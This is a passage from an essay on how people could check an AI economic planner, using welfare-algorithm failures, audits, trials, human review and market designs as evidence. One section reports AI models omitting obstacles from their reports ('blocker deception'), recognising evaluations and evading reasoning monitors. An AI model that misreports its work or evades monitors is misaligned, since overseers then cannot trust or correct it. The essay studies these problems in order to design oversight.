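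The critics also had resources the decision-makers did not control. De Liban's team ran workshops, made videos that at least 30,000 people saw, and supplied information to journalists. He credits press coverage with making the state fix errors in the algorithm, and pressure from legislators with ending its use. Legal Aid of Arkansas could hire lawyers, and television stations could pay reporters, without asking the agency they were criticising. An AI planner that allocated offices, computers and salaries would control its critics' resources, unless the law guaranteed them a budget.

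Courts can force a correction, which complaints cannot, and can also compel disclosure. Idaho refused to reveal the formula behind its home-care budgets, calling it a trade secret. Only a lawsuit revealed that the state had thrown away most of its data as unreliable and built the formula on the rest. Residents began calling lawyers in 2011 and 2012, but the court did not rule until 2016. Brown and colleagues conclude from such cases that relief can be temporary and "is almost always delayed".

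A successful appeal also may not help others with the same problem. WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* describes a Michigan woman who got a wrongful denial overturned with an attorney's help. The attorney blamed a computer error, but winning one appeal does not show how many other people the error affected.

### Audits, statistics and randomized trials

An auditor can look for errors that nobody has complained about by rechecking a random sample of decisions. If 1% of a planner's decisions are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in a sample of 300 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only one decision in 500 is wrong, the auditor needs to recheck about 1,500 for the same chance.

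The auditor also needs a standard that does not come from the planner. In Arkansas, a nurse could have visited 300 people and estimated the hours of care they needed without seeing the algorithm's answer. According to Brown and colleagues, a computer system in Michigan made roughly 48,000 fraud accusations against people claiming unemployment insurance, and a state review later found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. Such reviews work when someone can establish the facts of each case. A nurse can judge that Ledgerwood needs 56 hours of care, but she can't say whether the extra 24 hours are worth more than a new boiler for a school, a comparison that Mises thought required prices.

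Outside auditors may struggle to get access to the systems they want to examine. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports (2023) spent two years seeking the training data, model files and code of systems that governments use to assess people who apply for public services. They made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Rotterdam eventually gave them the model it had used to choose welfare recipients for investigation. Because they had the model, they could experiment on it and find, without waiting for victims to come forward, that it systematically cast suspicion on vulnerable groups.

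Statistics about people's lives can reveal failures across a whole economy. In 1976 the French demographer Emmanuel Todd used rising infant mortality, among other evidence, to argue that the Soviet system was in decline. Infant deaths are much easier to define than the value of steel, and they matter more. But an overseer can't use them to identify which decision went wrong, and the Soviet government stopped publishing the figures because they were bad. An independent statistics office would need its own staff to visit homes and hospitals.

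Randomized trials can show what an allocation achieves. In 2008 Oregon had room for about 10,000 more people in its Medicaid programme, and about 90,000 signed up, so it held a lottery. By comparing the winners with the losers, economists measured effects that nobody could have learned from the price of health insurance. After about two years, the winners had less depression and far fewer catastrophic medical bills, but their blood pressure and cholesterol had not improved significantly.

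When a good is too scarce for everyone who qualifies, a planner could allocate it by lottery, and the winners could then be compared with the losers. This kind of trial is hard to manipulate if outsiders watch the draw and collect the results. But somebody has to choose what to test, and a trial measures only the outcomes that its designers record. The planner could also ignore a bad result.

### Digital feedback

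Hayek saw market competition as a way of discovering things. *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* (Morozov, 2019) argues that it is not the only way, and that digital systems could find out what people need without it. Morozov imagines a system in which people report problems in their lives, argue about which ones matter, and find others with the skills to solve them. Without patents, anyone could copy the solutions for free.

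For production, he recommends a design by the economist Daniel Saros. At the start of each production cycle, people use an online catalogue to rank the products they want and say how many they expect to buy. They earn a bonus if their purchases match what they registered, and another if they buy less than the average person. Groups of workers plan their output from these figures and set prices low enough to sell all their stock before the next cycle. Customers' ratings affect the workers' bonuses.

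Journalists could compare what people registered in the catalogue with what they received, but the bonuses could distort the evidence. A family that registered ten loaves and then needed twelve might go without the extra two to protect its bonus, and its purchases would make the plan look right.

Ratings are also easy to fake, especially when AI can write thousands of plausible complaints in a minute. Saros would give each consumer a single digital identity, which would limit false ratings but would not stop a worker from offering favours for good ratings.

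Morozov argues that control of the system that collects feedback matters at least as much as ownership of the data. This matters for oversight because a planner that ran the catalogue could suppress complaints or decide which questions to ask. An independent body could run the catalogue instead, but the law would still have to require the planner to respond.

### People who review the algorithm's decisions

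A planner could also submit its decisions to human reviewers, but the reviewers may not feel able to question them. In Idaho, the law let people appeal their home-care budgets to a human official. According to the lawyer Richard Eppink in The Markup, the official would say that it was "beyond my authority and my expertise" to question the result.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He argued that agencies should show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

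Later experiments support him. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors, and paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect. An agency could therefore improve its reviews by choosing sceptical reviewers and making it easy to object.

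A reviewer's deference to the algorithm is hard to detect when the algorithm is usually right. If 99% of its decisions are correct, a reviewer who approves everything without reading will also be right 99% of the time. An outside body could detect such a reviewer by secretly adding 50 decisions it knows are wrong. A careful reviewer might catch 40 of them, while one who approves everything would catch none.

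The European Union's AI Act does not require such a test. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice faults, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article does not specify what share of errors they must catch.

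These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes such as awarding public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws. The Arkansas algorithm would probably have counted as high-risk under the Act. A system that divided steel between factories might not, because general economic planning is not among the uses the Act lists.

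### The planner's own reports

An AI planner could explain its decisions and report its own failures, but even honest reports would tend to miss the errors that matter most. The Arkansas software miscalculated the needs of people with cerebral palsy, yet it could have truthfully reported that everyone had received the hours it calculated for them. It could not have reported the miscalculation, because the same fault affected both the allocation and the figure for checking it.

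Current AI systems also fail to report some of the information they have. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) disclosed that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Added instructions substantially reduced the omissions in OpenAI's coding agent. On most alignment tests, the new models scored about the same as the earlier one.

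These models were doing office and programming tasks, so the results can't show how often an AI planner would hide a failure. They do show why someone else must know the facts, since a tester can catch the omission because she knows the file is missing. If a planner reported that it had supplied a town with medicine without mentioning that the lorry never arrived, only people in the town could correct it.

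Inspections may also make a planner look better than it is. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the system card's findings that Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a planner behaved better when it detected an inspection, announced audits would overestimate its usual performance. Inspectors could instead order goods as ordinary customers.

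### Designs that keep independent evidence

An AI planner could allocate most goods without controlling all the evidence about its performance, though each way of arranging this has a drawback.

| Design | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish shadow prices | Reveals private or security-sensitive data | The planner still decides what products are worth |
| Leave part of each sector to free trade | Takes some goods out of the plan | Prices reflect wealth as well as need |
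| Let people resell or refuse what they get | Poor people may sell things they need | Unsuitable for organs and personal care |
| Divide the economy among rival planners | Duplicates work and loses some coordination | Planners that use the same AI share its errors |

Published shadow prices would be more useful if the planner had to trade at them. Suppose the law required the planner to sell up to 1% of its steel to any factory at the published price. If the planner announced $200 a tonne when factories would pay $500, they would buy the whole 1% immediately, and everyone would see that the price was too low. This check would work only if the factories had their own money and a reason to spend it carefully, and only for goods that someone wants to buy.

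If part of a sector is traded freely, outsiders can see a price that the planner did not set. Suppose 1,000 people want a heater, there are 500 heaters, and the amounts people would pay for one are spread evenly between $0 and $100. The planner gives away 450, and the other 50 are sold to people who did not get one. If the planner chose the 450 people who value a heater most, the price will be about $50, the same as if all 500 had been for sale. If it chose people at random, many who badly want a heater will not have been given one, and they will bid the price up to about $91. An overseer who knew that the planner's shadow price was $50 could tell from the gap that something had gone wrong.

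The example assumes that everyone has a similar income and that nobody resells. With unequal incomes, a price of $91 might only mean that a few rich people had missed out. Allowing free trade alongside a plan also encourages corruption. In the 1980s China let factories sell what they made beyond their plan quotas at market prices, and people with official connections made fortunes by buying goods at the low plan price and reselling them at the market price.

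Letting people resell what the planner gives them produces a different kind of evidence, the number of sales. Suppose the planner gives away all 500 heaters. If they go to the people who value them most, nobody will sell. If they are given out at random, about 250 people who value a heater at less than $50 will sell to 250 who value one at more, at a price of about $50, and the number of sales will reveal the mistake. But if a pensioner sells her heater to buy food, the sale shows that she is poor, not that the planner was wrong to give it to her. Equal budgets, like the shares that food banks spend, would reduce this problem.

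Refusing a delivery requires no money, so a right to refuse would give poor people the same power as rich people. If half the households in a town sent back their milk, anybody could conclude that the planner had sent too much. Refusals show much less about shortages. Ledgerwood, for example, needed 56 hours of care and would hardly have refused the 32 he was offered.

Rival planners would restore people's ability to leave a planner that served them badly. Each person could take a fixed budget to the planner they chose, so a planner that wrongly cut people's care would lose members and resources. Overseers could also compare the planners' results. A similar comparison is already possible among American states, because each designs its own system for deciding who gets home care. *Calculated Need*, by Osman, Paul and Weil, compares the eligibility algorithms of five states. The planners would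 have to use different AI systems, because if they all used the same one, comparing them would not reveal an error it made everywhere.

A fixed budget would also give every planner a reason to avoid people like Ledgerwood, whose care costs more than average. Larger budgets for disabled people would remove that reason, but someone would have to assess how much care each of them needed, and Arkansas got that assessment wrong. The planners would also need steel, land and electricity. If one authority divided these among them, that authority would become the real planner and have no rival. If the planners bid against each other with budgets they could lose, they would create market prices for machines and materials.
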